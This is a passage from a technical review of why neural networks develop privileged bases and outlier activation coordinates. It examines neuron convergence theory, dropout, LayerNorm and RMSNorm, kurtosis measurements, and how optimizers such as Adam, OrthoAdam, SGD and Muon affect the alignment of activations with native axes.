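Both networks have a neuron that computes ReLU(x). The second neuron computes ReLU(−x) in one network and ReLU(x + c) in the other, and these respond to x in opposite ways. Each network depends on its own two neurons, but they share only the first.

The lack of convergence seems to conflict with studies of linear mode connectivity, in which researchers reorder one trained network's neurons to match another's, average the two networks' weights, and measure how much the error rises. In wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, earlier studies found a rise of less than two percentage points, which might suggest that the networks had learned nearly the same neurons.

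Brown and colleagues explain this differently. As they widened ResNet20, averaging did less harm, but the correlation between matched neurons hardly changed. Averaging also did less harm in wider networks when they skipped the matching. Even averaging a trained network with a random one with weights of the same size lowered accuracy less as width increased. Wide networks seem to tolerate the other network's weights as noise, so successful averaging is weak evidence that two networks share neurons.

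Later layers match better when two networks share their early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied and froze its first few blocks, and trained the rest again from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the correlation significantly in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and in a vision transformer. Removing the activation functions from the residual path of ResNet20 made little difference, so the better match does not seem to come from a fully linear path, which they had suspected might carry the early layers' axes forward.

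### When must two networks share neurons?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that hard tasks can force two networks to have matching neurons. The proof concerns networks whose values before the activation functions are related by an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. For ReLU networks, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose one affine map turns network A's values into network B's at some layer, and another does so at the next layer.
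2. When a neuron's input crosses zero, its ReLU switches on or off, and the next layer's values change slope. Each neuron therefore creates a bend along the surface where its input is zero.
3. Affine maps can move a bend but can't create or remove one, so every bend in A must correspond to a bend in B.
4. The position of the bend determines the neuron's input up to a constant factor. The neuron in A therefore matches a neuron in B.

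The two networks can't differ by an arbitrary rotation, because it would put ReLU's bends in the wrong places. Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, has no sharp bends, but its curvature also rules out an arbitrary rotation.

The argument applies only to neurons that the task uses. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's data and its outgoing weights are not all zero. In the second absolute-value network, the input to ReLU(x + c) never crosses zero, so the theorem doesn't require a match for that neuron. Both networks bend only at x = 0, where they agree.

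Let d be the number of neurons in A's layer, and let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that design can reach a given loss. If A reaches that loss, then

share of A's neurons that match ≥ m/d.

If a task requires a network to use 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 60% of the neurons must match. When affine maps relate the networks only approximately, another theorem gives the same bound minus an error term.

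Yamins and Nayebi also prove that agreement at the final layer can force agreement in earlier layers. The result requires that the networks have no redundant neurons, and it can fail for exceptional weights, which have zero probability if weights are drawn evenly from all possible values. Training does not draw weights this way. Yamins and Nayebi leave both the absence of redundancy and the effect of training as questions for future work.

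The bound may help explain why Brown and colleagues found so little convergence in wide networks. If a task needs 16 neurons, the bound guarantees a complete match in a layer of 16 but only about 3% in a layer of 512. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is often not small in practice, since larger models keep improving and so must be using much of their extra capacity. But Brown and colleagues also found a correlation well below 1 in the narrowest networks, where spare neurons are a less convincing explanation. Those networks may not have been close enough to affine copies of each other for the theorem to apply. The theorem explains how neurons could converge, but it can't reliably predict how many will until someone estimates m and the error term for real networks.

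In a transformer, the theory predicts shared axes for MLP neurons but not for residual-stream coordinates. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why an earlier study of the residual stream in vision transformers did not find privileged axes. De Varda and colleagues found a small advantage for the stream's native axes in language models. They note that the theory does not predict this, and propose testing whether the coordinates with the largest advantage take their input from MLP neurons that also recur across models.

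### Why dropout also singles out neurons

Dropout deletes native coordinates and never rotated ones, so it treats the native axes differently even in a layer without an activation function.

The effect of this can be calculated for a layer whose output is Wh and whose loss is the squared distance from a target y. Suppose dropout deletes each neuron with probability p and divides the surviving activations by 1 − p, which keeps their average the same. The average loss over all the random deletions is

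|y − Wh|² + (p/(1 − p)) × (h₁²|w₁|² + … + hₙ²|wₙ|²),

where wᵢ is the column of W that multiplies neuron i. A rotation that W absorbs leaves the first term unchanged but can change the second.

Now suppose the layer represents one feature along a direction u, and the next layer reads it along the same direction. The second term is then proportional to

u₁⁴ + … + uₙ⁴.

This sum is 1 if the feature lies on a single neuron, ½ if two neurons share it equally, and 1/n if all n neurons do. Dropout therefore favors spreading a feature over many neurons. Zhou and colleagues likewise concluded that dropout spreads information about each class over many channels in AlexNet.

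With several features, dropout can have the opposite effect. An informal experiment added dropout to the hidden layer of the toy network that has no hidden ReLU. Without dropout, this network has no preferred axes. All features were equally important, and each was active 20% of the time. The experiment trained many networks with two hidden neurons and recorded the direction of the longest feature vector in each.

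Without dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle. At low dropout rates, they avoided the native axes, as the calculation for one feature predicts. Above about 50%, they lined up with the axes. Alignment at high rates also appeared in networks with more hidden neurons. When features were active more often, the effect was much weaker or disappeared.

Dropout creates a privileged basis at both low and high rates, but only high rates align features with the neurons. At low rates, features consistently avoid the neurons, which still meets the definition because it distinguishes the neurons from other directions.

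One possible reason for the change is that, at dropout rate p, a feature spread over k neurons survives intact with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At a rate of 60%, that probability is 40% for a feature on one neuron and 16% for a feature on two. Losing half of a feature may be harmless if the layer stores nothing else, but when features share neurons, the remaining half may look like a different feature. In the experiment, dropout also seemed to reduce superposition in general, although this result was less clear.

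The toy network and AlexNet results don't contradict each other, because the networks differ in architecture, in how often features are active, and in whether the layer already has an activation function that favours its neurons. To isolate dropout's contribution in a larger network, a researcher could rotate a layer's activations, apply dropout to the rotated coordinates, and rotate back. If dropout controls where features lie, the features should move towards or away from the rotated axes instead of the neuron axes.

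## What normalization layers contribute

No activation function acts on the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, yet a few coordinates reach extreme values in trained models. Normalization is an obvious possible cause because it is the one notable step in a standard transformer that treats each coordinate individually. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the outlier coordinates in BERT have extreme normalization weights, but training could have adjusted those weights to suit coordinates that were already large.

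### The two parts of LayerNorm that depend on the axes

LayerNorm, the normalization step in BERT and GPT-2, works on one token's vector x at a time. It computes

yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − m)/s + βᵢ,

where m is the mean of the vector's d coordinates and s is their standard deviation. The gain γᵢ and the bias βᵢ are learned.

Two parts of this formula depend on the choice of axes: subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gains. Subtracting m from every coordinate is the same as computing

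x − (u·x)u, with u = (1, 1, …, 1)/√d.

Subtracting the mean from a layer's activations is the same as ablating the all-ones direction. That direction makes the same angle with every native axis, and any rotation that leaves it in place also leaves the subtraction unchanged, so the subtraction gives no reason to expect a few particular coordinates to stand out.

The gains do treat every native axis separately. After training, however, the next weight matrix W can absorb them. If x̂ is the normalized vector and D is the diagonal matrix of gains, then

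W(Dx̂ + β) = (WD)x̂ + Wβ.

The next layer can absorb the normalization gains if WD replaces its weight matrix W and Wβ is added to its bias. This works in models such as GPT-2 and Llama, where each block takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input. In BERT, the normalized vector is the stream itself, so the gains also scale the part that bypasses the next block, and that block's weights can't absorb them completely.

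Absorbing the gains doesn't remove their influence on training. Let w be column i of W, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined column γᵢw. A short calculation, not taken from a paper, shows that one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the combined column by approximately

−η[γᵢ²G + (w·G)w].

Without a separate gain, the change would be −ηG. Doubling a coordinate's gain makes the first term four times as large, so training can affect the axes differently even though the gains are unnecessary in the finished network.

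### RMSNorm with a single gain

RMSNorm, which Llama uses, leaves out the mean and the bias. The usual version still has one gain per coordinate, but a version with a single gain α computes

RMSNorm(x) = αx/RMS(x), where RMS(x) = |x|/√d.

A rotation Q doesn't change the length of x, so RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x). SliceGPT relies on this property for pruning. *ARO* (2026) points out that the weights can therefore absorb any rotation of the residual stream exactly, leaving the transformer's function unchanged. If such a model still develops special axes in its stream, the cause must be training or numerical rounding.

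### Kurtosis as a test that needs no ablation

To detect special axes without choosing a cut-off for "extreme", Elhage and colleagues used kurtosis. They treated the d coordinates of one token's vector as d samples and computed

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − m)⁴ / s⁴,

then averaged the result over many tokens. The fourth power gives large values far more weight than small ones.

If the axes are arbitrary, the kurtosis should be 3:

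1. With no special axes, each feature lies along a random direction.
2. One way to draw a random direction is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and scale the resulting vector to length one. Its entries therefore behave like Gaussian samples.
3. The activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A sum of scaled Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian.
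4. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

For a random direction in 1,280 dimensions, the expected value is about 2.995. The argument doesn't depend on how often features are active, because it concerns the coordinates of one vector at a time.

A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that the axes are arbitrary. If every coordinate held its own feature and the features' strengths were Gaussian, the representation would be aligned with its native axes and still have a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be inactive most of the time. A kurtosis below 3 can also be a sign of alignment. A vector whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, in equal numbers, has a kurtosis of 1, and a random rotation would raise it to about 3.

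A high score can come from a single coordinate. Suppose 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and one has the value 20. Ignoring the tiny effect of the mean:

- The average square is (1,279 + 400)/1,280, or about 1.31.
- The average fourth power is (3 × 1,279 + 160,000)/1,280, or about 128.
- The kurtosis is 128/1.31², or about 74.

The one large coordinate supplies 24% of the squared length but 98% of the fourth-power total. Without it, the kurtosis would be 3. Randomly rotating the other 1,279 coordinates among themselves would barely change the kurtosis, so a value of 74 doesn't show whether they are aligned with anything.

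The maximum score also grows with the width of the layer. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, analyse a Gaussian vector with one very large coordinate and show that its kurtosis is roughly proportional to the number of coordinates, d. This makes scores hard to compare between models of different widths and between papers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, average each coordinate's squared activation over many inputs before computing the score, which then ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally active, to d, when one dominates.

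### Removing LayerNorm's dependence on the axes

Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer of their 1,280-coordinate model, but their criterion was lenient. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and counted a coordinate if its value was above 6 or below −6 on even one of those 131,072 tokens. However, kurtosis was also far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

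A model trained with the single-gain RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed. Outliers can therefore form without the two axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm.

### The numerical-precision hypothesis

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested another cause, the limited precision of floating-point numbers. These keep a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one can lose the small one. A network might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features on separate axes.

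For example, the 16-bit half-precision format can store only even whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. If one feature is 3,000 and another is 0.4, two separate coordinates can store both accurately. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates are about 2,121.6 and −2,121.0, which round to 2,122 and −2,122. Rotating back gives about 3,001 and 0, so the small feature is lost.

Elhage and colleagues first tested whether rounding favors the native axes in the trained RMSNorm model by applying a random rotation to all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream. The rotation would leave the outputs unchanged if arithmetic were exact. The loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation. Rotations tended to increase it slightly, but by much less than the usual difference between models trained from different random seeds. Rounding therefore gives the native axes almost no advantage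 when the trained model makes predictions.

Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also vary greatly in size. The two models that they trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks test this. One used the same rotation everywhere, so all the blocks shared a set of axes that differed from the stream's stored coordinates. The other used a different rotation for every read and write, so no two blocks shared their axes. The heavy tails appeared in different places:

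| Model | Stored coordinates of the stream | Coordinates entering the MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No added rotation | Heavy tails | Heavy tails |
| One shared rotation | Kurtosis almost exactly 3 | Tails about as heavy as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Kurtosis almost exactly 3 | Small tails, mostly in early layers |

If rounding in the stream caused the alignment, the outliers should lie along the stream's stored coordinates, where the model adds up the blocks' outputs. In the shared-rotation model, they instead lay along the axes on which the blocks' weights were stored. The independent-rotation model also trained well even though its parts worked on unrelated axes, which would be surprising if numerical precision required a common set. Elhage and colleagues call this evidence strong but not airtight. It does not rule out rounding inside the blocks, which still takes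 place on the axes where the outliers appear.

The weak tails in the independent-rotation model suggest that outliers build up when many layers share the same axes. When each block has its own rotation, a value that is large on one axis in one block is spread over nearly all the axes in the next. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that layers in ordinary transformers share axes in a similar way. The same coordinate was the largest outlier in 54% of layers in a 160-million-parameter model and in 92% of layers in a 290-million-parameter model.

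These experiments don't identify what in training singles out the axes, though Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimizer. They also don't show whether outliers would form without normalization, because every model in the study still normalized its activations.

### Do separate gains make a difference?

Later studies also found that outliers can form without separate gains. He et al. trained transformers of about 130 million parameters with LayerNorm, RMSNorm, and RMSNorm without a learned gain. Outliers appeared in all three cases, and the version without a gain had the highest kurtosis.

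But separate gains can evidently sustain outliers even when the optimizer doesn't favour the native axes. In 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam, the average kurtosis was 245 with LayerNorm, 230 with the usual RMSNorm and 140 with a single gain. When they used an optimizer designed not to favour the native axes, kurtosis fell to 3.0 with a single gain but was 188 with LayerNorm and 381 with the usual RMSNorm.

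All six of these models used a modified attention function that lets an attention head give little weight to every token. With ordinary attention, the single-gain model reached a kurtosis of 323 even with the changed optimizer, so kurtosis also depends on something other than gains and the optimizer. The differences between the high scores mean less than they seem to, because a change in one very large coordinate could account for most of them.

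Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found a similar interaction in models with 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that doesn't rescale each weight separately, for all but the embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors. This lowered excess kurtosis only from 1,819 to 1,575. Adding both a single-gain RMSNorm and a learned matrix that could spread any outliers from the embeddings over many coordinates lowered it to 0.04, but neither addition was enough alone.

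The final model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, about the same as the Adam model's 41.5. It also stayed free of outliers in a longer run on a trillion tokens. Good performance at this scale evidently doesn't require outlier coordinates. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the gains, because the embeddings and the optimizer also changed.

### Why normalization may encourage large values

Replacing separate gains with a single one leaves the normalization itself in place. He and colleagues removed the normalization layers before the attention and MLP blocks. To keep training stable, they scaled down each block's contribution to the stream and limited how narrowly attention could focus, mainly by normalizing the vectors that attention compares. At 1.2 billion parameters, the changed model and the ordinary one both had a perplexity of 13.9. The changed model's kurtosis stayed at or below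 about 20 on their scale, while the ordinary model's peak was sometimes more than 100 times higher in the same layer.

Normalization therefore seems to encourage outliers, even though they can arise without its axis-dependent parts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, propose that the large coordinates are useful because they shrink all the others during normalization. In the kurtosis example, the coordinate with value 20 makes the others about 13% smaller.

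The gains in their models fit this account. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, most gains were close to 1. Coordinate 304 was large on nearly every token, but its gain was as low as 0.004. It therefore affects the scale of the other coordinates but contributes little directly to the next block.

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by changing the normalization in models with 2 billion parameters:

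- **No shared scale.** They replaced RMSNorm with a function that applies tanh to each coordinate separately, so no coordinate could rescale the others. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose from 1.96 to 2.22.
- **A limit on large values.** They kept RMSNorm but capped the activations in the stream. Training failed with a cap of 100 or less. With a cap of 1,000, the loss rose by 0.006.
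- **Another way to rescale.** They multiplied each normalized coordinate by a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. In a model that already had a similar mechanism in its attention blocks, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss fell slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951.

Tanh acts on each native axis separately, while RMSNorm without separate gains favors no axis. If outliers came simply from having an axis-dependent operation in this position, tanh should make them more likely. However, the tanh model trained successfully only at a much lower learning rate, which may also have reduced its outliers. The third change is better evidence for the explanation because it reduced the outliers without harming the model.

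Outliers may be more than a side effect of training, since large values may help a model control the scale of its activations. But this doesn't explain why outliers lie on native coordinates. RMS(x) depends only on the length of x, so normalization shrinks the perpendicular part of the vector by the same amount whichever direction a value of 20 lies along. The independent-rotation model is consistent with this, because it performed normally without heavy tails in the residual stream's stored coordinates. That model could have controlled the scale with a large component spread evenly over many coordinates, which wouldn't raise the kurtosis, but Elhage and colleagues don't report looking for one.

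The evidence on massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens, is less clear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they persisted throughout the network without the RMSNorm before the MLP block. Without the MLP block itself, they still appeared in intermediate layers but faded in deeper ones. The paper concludes that the MLP block produces and sustains these values, while RMSNorm mainly affects their size. He et al. and Qiu et al. changed the normalization throughout the network, which may explain why they found larger effects.

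Normalization may also help layers align to common axes. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) trained 16-layer networks on handwritten digits. Each layer multiplied its input by a matrix and added the result to the input, with no activation function. The researchers found the input direction that each weight matrix amplifies most. The average absolute cosine between these directions in neighbouring layers was 0.26 without normalization and 0.67 with LayerNorm, compared with about 0.05 for random directions.

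Jeong and colleagues explain that, without normalization, the axes between any two layers of such a network can be rotated independently, because the neighbouring matrices can compensate. A nonlinear step inside each layer removes most of this freedom but may still allow the same rotation throughout the network. Their measure shows only that layers agree with one another, which they could do without agreeing on the native axes. Normalization could therefore help outliers build up across layers without determining which axes they lie on.

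## What optimizers contribute

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, causes the outlier coordinates in the residual stream because it rescales each weight's gradient separately, which makes its updates depend on the choice of axes. Gradient descent, the simplest alternative, does not have this dependence.

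### Why gradient descent has no preferred axes

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, call an optimizer rotation-equivariant if rotating the loss landscape rotates the whole path of training and changes nothing else. Let w be the vector of all the network's weights, f(w) its loss, and R a rotation. The rotated loss is f_R(w) = f(Rᵀw), and its gradient at Rw is R∇f(w). One step of gradient descent from Rw therefore gives

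Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w)),

where η is the learning rate. The result is the ordinary step, rotated. The same holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of data, and for SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients.

In a transformer whose normalization has a single gain, any rotation of the residual stream can be absorbed by rotating the weights, which leaves the loss unchanged. If SGD takes one set of Gaussian starting weights to a trained network, it takes the rotated starting weights, which are equally likely, to the rotated network. SGD should therefore produce every orientation of the stream equally often, and the kurtosis should be close to 3. The argument doesn't apply to the neurons inside an MLP, because their activation function already singles out their axes.

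### Adam's update

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of its gradient g and a running average v of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for having started at zero, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The squaring and the division act on each weight separately.

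Suppose a network has two weights and its first gradient is (3, 4). Then m̂ and √v̂ are both (3, 4), so Adam changes the weights by −η(1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step is −η(1, 0), which is −η(0.6, 0.8) on the original axes. Gradient descent moves along (0.6, 0.8) in both cases, but Adam does so only with the rotated axes.

Maes and colleagues point out that swapping two weights or reversing the sign of one doesn't affect Adam in this way. Adam therefore singles out the native axes as a set but doesn't favour any one of them. This fits the finding that separately trained copies of BERT have outliers in different positions.

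### A small transformer trained with Adam and with SGD

In 2024, two researchers trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer using either Adam or SGD with momentum on TinyStories, a collection of simple, machine-written children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0, the value for a Gaussian distribution, throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

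The two researchers write that they "conclusively" show Adam to be the cause. The evidence is strong that changing the optimizer removed the outliers in this model. SGD's longer training is an unlikely explanation, since it gave outliers more steps in which to form. But besides treating axes differently, Adam and SGD take steps of different sizes and may reach different solutions with the same loss. One small model and one dataset can't show that the result holds for larger transformers, or that Adam is enough to produce outliers in every architecture.

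Kurtosis also measures how extreme the coordinates are, not how much the network depends on them. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates trained language models to remove outliers from their hidden states without changing their outputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and have very different kurtosis. The SGD result is evidence about the alignment claim, but evidence for the importance claim would require deleting coordinates and random directions in both models.

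### Keeping Adam but moving its axes

Kaul and colleagues used an optimizer called OrthoAdam to separate Adam's axes from its other properties. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's update, and rotates the result back before changing the weights. Each set of weights has its own matrix. OrthoAdam still rescales every coordinate separately, but its coordinates no longer correspond to those of the residual stream.

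The comparison with other optimizers used 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models. Every model in the table used a single normalization gain and the modified attention function that lets a head give little weight to every token.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
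| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

RMSProp divides by √v but doesn't average the gradient, and it still produces outliers, so momentum isn't necessary for them. OrthoAdam is the more informative comparison because it reached almost the same perplexity as Adam in the same number of steps, so the objection that SGD models train for longer mostly doesn't apply.

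OrthoAdam may have lowered kurtosis by moving the large component off the native axes without making it much smaller. At the usual width of 768 for a model of this size, a component of 432 along a random direction would have a largest coordinate of only about 50, close to OrthoAdam's largest activation of 43.5. SGD's lower values suggest that the component is actually smaller, unless it is spread unusually evenly. Comparing the variance along the activations' largest principal components would settle whether the component shrank, because rotation doesn't change that variance.

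The effect also depends on the attention function. In a longer set of runs, Kaul and colleagues varied the optimizer and the attention function independently, and measured the first token separately from the others. The Llama models used the Llama 2 design with 130 million parameters.

| Optimizer and attention | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama, first token | Llama, later tokens |
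|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Adam, modified | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| OrthoAdam, modified | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Changing only the optimizer removed most of the kurtosis on later tokens in GPT-2, but almost none in the Llama model. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary contributor to outliers, but the Llama result shows that ordinary attention can sustain them after the optimizer's axes have moved. Changing both the optimizer and attention in a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters reduced kurtosis on later tokens from 351.9 to 3.0 and slightly improved perplexity. The runs at that size don't separate the effects of the two changes.

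### Does Adam benefit from the native axes?

If rotating Adam's axes doesn't slow training, their alignment with the weights is an accident of how programmers store a network. Maes and colleagues tested this by rotating gradients before giving them to Adam and rotating the updates back. The method resembles OrthoAdam, but they measured training speed, not the alignment of activations.

A full rotation matrix for 124 million weights would be far too large to store, so the weights were shuffled and divided into blocks, and the same smaller random rotation was applied to each block. Increasing the block size stopped affecting performance well below the size used.

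Rotating all the weights together slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer, but hardly affected ResNet-50, a convolutional network. So Adam benefits from the native axes in transformers. This is consistent with the small perplexity difference for OrthoAdam, because a slower run can still end at a similar perplexity, and OrthoAdam rotates each set of weights separately instead of mixing weights from different layers.

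The cost depended on which weights the rotation mixed:

- Mixing only the weights that lead into the same output neuron did no significant harm and slightly helped GPT-2.
- Mixing the weights that leave the same input neuron slowed training.
- Mixing all the weights in a layer slowed it further, and mixing weights across layers slowed it most.

The first kind of rotation keeps different output neurons apart, while the others mix them. Adam seems to gain from scaling output neurons separately, rather than from scaling each of a neuron's incoming weights. Maes and colleagues also found that Adam's values of v were more alike after training with the global rotation. The effective learning rates therefore varied less, which made Adam less adaptive.

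Maes and colleagues also found that GPT-2 trained faster than it did on the native axes when they rotated each layer onto axes taken from its own gradient matrix G. The new axes were the columns of U and V in the singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and S is diagonal. They updated these axes every 200 steps. Adam evidently doesn't have to work on the neurons' own coordinates for training to go well.

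### Learning rates and adaptivity

He et al. adjusted Adam's settings before replacing it with another optimizer. Lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers in several kinds of transformer without slowing convergence in those tests. Raising ε also reduced outliers, which suggests more specifically that Adam's per-weight scaling contributes to them, because ε limits how much that scaling can differ between weights.

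For example, suppose √v̂ is 10⁻³ for one weight and 10⁻⁶ for another. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the second weight's effective learning rate is about 990 times the first's. With ε = 10⁻⁵, it is about 92 times the first's. If ε were much larger than both values of √v̂, the two weights would have almost the same effective learning rate, and Adam would behave like SGD with momentum.

They then compared AdamW, a common version of Adam, with SOAP, which applies the same kind of update along axes calculated from recent gradients. Unlike OrthoAdam's random axes, SOAP's axes change as the gradients change. The table covers 125-million-parameter models trained on books and Wikipedia without dropout and with the higher learning rate. They measured kurtosis on their own scale, which starts at 1.

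| Architecture | AdamW | AdamW with larger ε | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with LayerNorm before each block | 61.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary normalization, gated attention | 28.8 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| No normalization before the blocks | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The ordinary model's perplexity also improved, from 15.40 with AdamW to 14.80 with SOAP, so SOAP didn't reduce outliers by training the model badly. Gated attention benefited much less from SOAP than the other two designs did. Neither normalization nor the optimizer alone explains all the results in the table. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization and optimizers that scale each weight separately.

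The other training settings also matter. With the original learning rate and optimizer, removing dropout increased the ordinary model's kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7. This experiment changed only dropout, but it doesn't show whether dropout discouraged large coordinates directly or by making the model learn more slowly.

He and colleagues also compared Adam and SGD on image classification, using a fully connected network that learned at similar speeds with both. SGD again produced smaller outliers. This helps with the problem of unequal training lengths, although the network was not a language model. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they increased Adam's ε instead of changing the optimizer. Peak kurtosis fell from over 600 to below 10, but training became significantly slower.

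### Why Muon's update rotates with the network

Muon scales whole weight matrices instead of single weights. It averages recent gradients into a matrix and changes all that matrix's nonzero singular values to approximately 1. With the decomposition used above, the update replaces

G = USVᵀ with UVᵀ.

If P and Q rotate the layer's outputs and inputs, the gradient becomes PGQᵀ = (PU)S(QV)ᵀ. Muon then produces PUVᵀQᵀ, which is the original update with the same rotations applied. The approximation Muon uses in practice also has this property, because it is built from matrix products such as GGᵀG, which rotate in the same way.

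To compare Muon with Adam, suppose the earlier gradient (3, 4) is the first column of a two-by-two gradient matrix whose second column is zero. Muon changes the first column to approximately (0.6, 0.8), while Adam's first step changes it to (1, 1). Muon is equivariant to rotations of the activation spaces on either side of the matrix, which are the relevant ones for a privileged basis. It is not equivariant to every rotation of the weights, since an arbitrary rotation could scramble the matrix's entries.

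Adam and Muon can still agree when the gradient lies along the native axes. If the gradient G is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, both turn it into the identity matrix. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that simplified versions of the two optimizers follow exactly the same path in deep linear networks with only diagonal weights. The paper also found that small transformers trained with SGD generalized to an unseen version of a task, while those trained with Muon did not. Replacing SGD with Muon can therefore change what a network learns, even though neither optimizer has preferred axes.

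Some variants of Muon make the update depend on the native axes again. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes NorMuon, which adds separate learning rates for neurons and normalizes each row of the update. In the example, giving both rows a length of one would turn (0.6, 0.8) back into (1, 1). A study of privileged bases needs to specify the exact update, since the name "Muon" alone doesn't establish rotation equivariance.

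### What Outlier-Safe Pre-Training changed

Park and colleagues kept Adam for the embeddings in most of their Muon runs because using Muon there slowed training by a further 6%. The table shows how excess kurtosis changed when they combined Muon with a single normalization gain and with their embedding projection, a learned matrix that spreads out embedding outliers. They trained each 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

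| Optimizer | Single gain | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | No | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | No | No | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | No | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | No | Yes | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Training the embeddings with Muon as well lowered excess kurtosis by more than three quarters. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers spread through the whole network once they form anywhere. The embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so training them with Adam can create a privileged basis there even if another optimizer trains every later block.

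How much the optimizer contributed to the final result is unknown, because the comparison has no Adam model with both the single gain and the embedding projection. Such a model might still have large outliers, or the two changes might remove most of them without Muon. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) likewise cautions that the optimizer's effect must be separated from the architecture's.

Park and colleagues' result also complicates the role that Kaul and colleagues give to attention. Their final model used ordinary attention and still had almost no excess kurtosis, even though many heads still focused on the first tokens. Strong attention to those tokens therefore doesn't require outliers. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) had earlier reported a similar result on a toy task, where replacing Adam with SGD removed massive activations but not the attention pattern. The remaining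 outliers in Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam models may come from another interaction between attention and the optimizer, or from the embeddings, which those models handled differently.

*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) later compared Adam and Muon using LoRA, a method that adapts a trained model by learning small additions to its weights, and found much weaker effects. Models trained with Muon had slightly lower kurtosis on four benchmarks and slightly higher kurtosis on a fifth. This isn't strong evidence against an effect during the original training, because nothing about rotation equivariance would make an optimizer remove axes that an earlier optimizer had already made special.

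### How scaling each weight could produce outliers

Adam's lack of rotation equivariance explains why special axes can form, but not why activations become concentrated on a few of them. Adam's first step gives nearly every weight an update of the same size. If activations followed the same pattern, their coordinates would tend towards equal magnitudes, with a kurtosis near 1 rather than above 100. Explaining the outliers therefore requires studying the effect of many steps.

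One possibility is that Adam speeds up learning on coordinates with small but consistent gradients. Consider two weights with the same average gradient, 0.001. The first weight's gradient never changes, while the second's also has random noise of 1 or −1. Over many steps:

| Optimizer | Average step for the quiet weight | Average step for the noisy weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.001η | 0.001η |
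| Adam on the native axes | η | about 0.001η |
| Adam on axes rotated by 45 degrees | about 0.0014η | about 0.0014η |

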